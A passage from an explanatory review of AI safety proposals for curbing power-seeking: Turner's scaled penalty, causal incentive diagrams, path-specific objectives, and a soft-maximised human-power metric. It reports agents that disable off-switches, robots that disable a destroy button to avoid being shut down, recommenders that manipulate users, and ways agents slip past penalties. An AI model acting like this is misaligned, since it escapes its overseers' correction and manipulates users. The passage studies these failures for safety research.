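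This version needs no list of outside goals because the designer already knows the task. Turner argues that if the penalty keeps the agent from becoming much better at the task, it also limits how much better the agent can become at pursuing its full objective. The full objective is the task reward minus the penalty, so the most the agent can attain on it is never more than the most it could attain on the task alone.

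The penalty also removes the agent's simplest reason to substitute one kind of control for another. In the earlier worked example, the agent switched to control that the feature list omitted once the penalty on measured control became too high. Here, the penalty applies to both kinds to the extent that they help with the task. If 4,995 extra coins wouldn't help, collecting them carries no penalty, but the agent also has no task-related reason to collect them.

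Dividing by the cost of inaction also makes slow accumulation visible. Suppose the scheduling agent's task pays 1 when the van first runs a new route, and the agent is d steps away. Earning a coin brings it one step closer, so the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\gamma^{d-1}-\gamma^{d}}{\gamma^{d}-\gamma^{d+1}}=\frac{\lambda}{\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, this is 1.11λ whether the route is seven or a hundred steps away. Without the scaling, the change at a hundred steps was almost too small to detect. But in practice the agent would have to estimate the ratio of two tiny numbers, and small errors in either could greatly distort the result.

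In the example, the penalty also discourages what the designer wants the agent to do, because earning coins for the new route is a gain in power. Critics of the proposal argued that, depending on λ, such an agent would either do nothing or simply maximise its task reward. They also pointed out that it has no reason to avoid side effects that don't affect its own task, which AUP with random auxiliary goals can discourage. For example, the penalty doesn't deter the agent from breaking the vase if the vase has nothing to do with the task.

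Turner suggested starting with a very large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if catastrophic plans carry a much larger penalty than useful ones, such as ten times larger. The scaling may make that gap harder to achieve. When no immediate reward is at stake, the most effective step available to the agent carries a penalty of λ/γ, whether it is a small step or a seizure of the company's bank account. Any large difference in penalty between the plans would have to come from the number of such steps they need.

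Like AUP, the penalty misses power gained through variables that the world model leaves out and through extra computing power. In Armstrong's reply, a carefully timed helper exploits the comparison with doing nothing, which the formula still includes.

There is little experimental evidence. In the small off-switch world, a trial-and-error agent under the earlier penalty with auxiliary goals disabled the switch at values of λ up to 1. Under the new penalty, it did so only at values up to 0.125. Two years later, Turner acknowledged in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that he had no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

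### Finding out which variables an agent has a reason to control

A designer may be able to remove an agent's incentive to gain control without measuring that control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the agent's decision, each variable in the environment and the reward, and arrows showing what directly affects what.

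An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if controlling it is a way to earn reward. To test for this, suppose the agent could choose how its decision affects that variable, while everything else about the decision stayed the same. The incentive exists if that choice would change the agent's expected reward. A diagram provably allows such an incentive if and only if some path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward.

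In the main example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommendation system chooses posts, the posts influence a user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on. The system is rewarded for clicks, so it may have a reason to make the user's opinions more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, but the system still has a reason to find posts that the user would have liked before any such change.

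The same test applies to the office robot. If placing an order changes the supply account, the money buys a faster cart, and the cart speeds up deliveries, there is a path from the robot's decision through the account to its reward. A power penalty that omits the account does not cover this path. The diagram shows the problem without an estimate of how much the money is worth.

A causal diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. A path means only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create an incentive, so a diagram of a realistic office might flag nearly everything the robot can affect. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known in advance and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in their diagrams. For example, an agent might open a new account that the designer didn't include in the diagram.

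### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use this analysis to train agents. They call part of the state, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy for a motivated agent to manipulate. Their method trains the agent on how its actions affect reward, excluding any effect that passes through the delicate part.

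To calculate this, the designer chooses a default action, such as doing nothing, and predicts how the delicate variables would develop under it. The designer then rewards each of the agent's possible actions as if the delicate variables had followed that default course. The agent may still change those variables, but it gets no reward in training for doing so.

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest demonstration, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues regard this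 as the right behaviour in many cases, since the agent adapts to changes without causing them for its own benefit. AUP differs in that it penalises changes in what the agent can attain, whatever the agent's reason for making them.

This approach would suit Oberman's adviser. Suppose the designer treats the user's reliance as delicate and calculates approval as if reliance had stayed at zero. A message that builds reliance then earns slightly less approval than the most helpful answer and brings no later benefit, so the adviser's best policy is always to give the most helpful answer, however much weight it gives to future approval.

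An agent with no reason to change a variable may still change it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues must therefore also assume what they call stability, meaning that unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to do harm. This assumption failed in their second experiment, a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even completely random recommendations caused some. Similarly, people might come to rely on a helpful adviser simply because it is right most of the time.

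The calculation added less than 15% to training time in this simulation, but it is harder in real settings. Beyond a single time step, the designer can't determine from experiments alone how much of an action's effect travels along a particular path, and so needs a simulator or further assumptions. The designer must also observe the delicate variables at least partly, which is difficult for beliefs and trust.

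The method works even when a measure's goals differ from the agent's actual uses for a variable, because the designer doesn't have to know what the agent would do with its influence. But someone still has to put the variable in the diagram and decide to protect it. A designer could instead list the few paths through which the agent may earn reward and cut all the others. The office robot, for example, might earn reward only through its own movements and the parcels it carries, with everything else held to its default course. This would protect every other variable in the simulator, but it would also stop the robot from learning useful habits such as asking a colleague to hold a door.

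### Measuring people's power instead

The remaining approach gives up on measuring the agent and asks what people can still do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should pursue human power as its objective. They revised the metric a year later in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. In the newer version, a person h in state s has power

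$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

where g runs over goals the person might have, and C is the probability that they would attain g, with a discount for delay. This probability comes from a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and the suggested value is 2, which gives reliable options more weight than uncertain ones.

Suppose an employee might want any one of four office supplies and can always get the one they choose. Ignoring delay, the sum is 4 and the employee has 2 bits of power. If the robot then spends so much of the supply budget that each request succeeds only half the time, the sum drops to 4 × 0.5², or 1, and the employee's power falls to zero. The metric captures this loss without a feature for the budget, as long as the world model includes the budget.

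The model of human behaviour also keeps Heitzig and Potham's metric from rewarding useless options. Adding options never lowers empowerment, but it eventually lowers power under their metric because people choose wrongly more often when they have more options. With ζ = 2 and a moderate error rate, power is highest at about six options.

To combine people's power, the formula gives extra weight to those who have least:

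$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit of power each give a total of 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, the total becomes negative however powerful the other becomes. This makes it harder to justify harming a bystander, which Yang and colleagues observed when an assistant counted only one user's power. Another formula combines P over time and across uncertain futures.

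### Why the system shouldn't maximise the metric fully

Heitzig and Potham don't want a system to choose whichever action scores highest. They accept that their metrics "will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power, and that full maximisation could drive those aspects to undesirable levels, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems. Their system therefore chooses at random, with better actions more likely:

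$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;2^{\beta\,Q(s,a)}$$

Q is the long-term human power, in bits, that the system expects after action a, and β sets how strongly the system favours actions with higher Q. With β = 5, an action is 32 times as likely to be chosen if its Q is one bit higher, but only 1.4 times as likely if its Q is a tenth of a bit higher. Small differences in Q, which may reflect errors in the metric, therefore have little effect on the system's choice.

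The random choice that gives this protection also means the system sometimes picks an action the metric rates as worse. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a good action and an irreversible one that leaves people 2 bits worse off. With β = 5 it picks the bad one about once in 1,025 choices, so over 1,000 choices the chance of at least one mistake is about 62%. A higher β reduces that risk but brings the system closer to full maximisation. Random choice is safest when the mistakes the metric can detect are reversible, and the designer can't assume that they always will be.

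The published test is small. In a grid world, a person stood behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know where they wanted to go. In all five training runs, with β = 5, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham call for independent teams to look for ways the approach could fail.

### An agent can still become powerful

This objective places no direct limit on the agent's own power. Both papers describe a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. The robot may gain far more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem if human power rises too. It clearly is a problem for a designer who wanted a power penalty because the agent's goals might be wrong, since the people's gains depend on the robot continuing to cooperate.

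The objective can also lead the robot to disable its off-switch, which AUP's designers counted as a side effect to prevent. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or to lose too much power while it is paused. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. The robot might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false expectations helped them to attain more goals.

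Choosing the set of possible goals can reintroduce a feature list. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires that every state satisfies at least one goal, which is a weak condition. In the office, three goals would meet it, one for the employee being in each room, because the employee is always in one of them. A robot using those goals could empty the supply account without lowering anyone's measured power. The paper outlines an alternative that doesn't need a separately chosen set of goals, but the world model must still distinguish a full account from an empty one.
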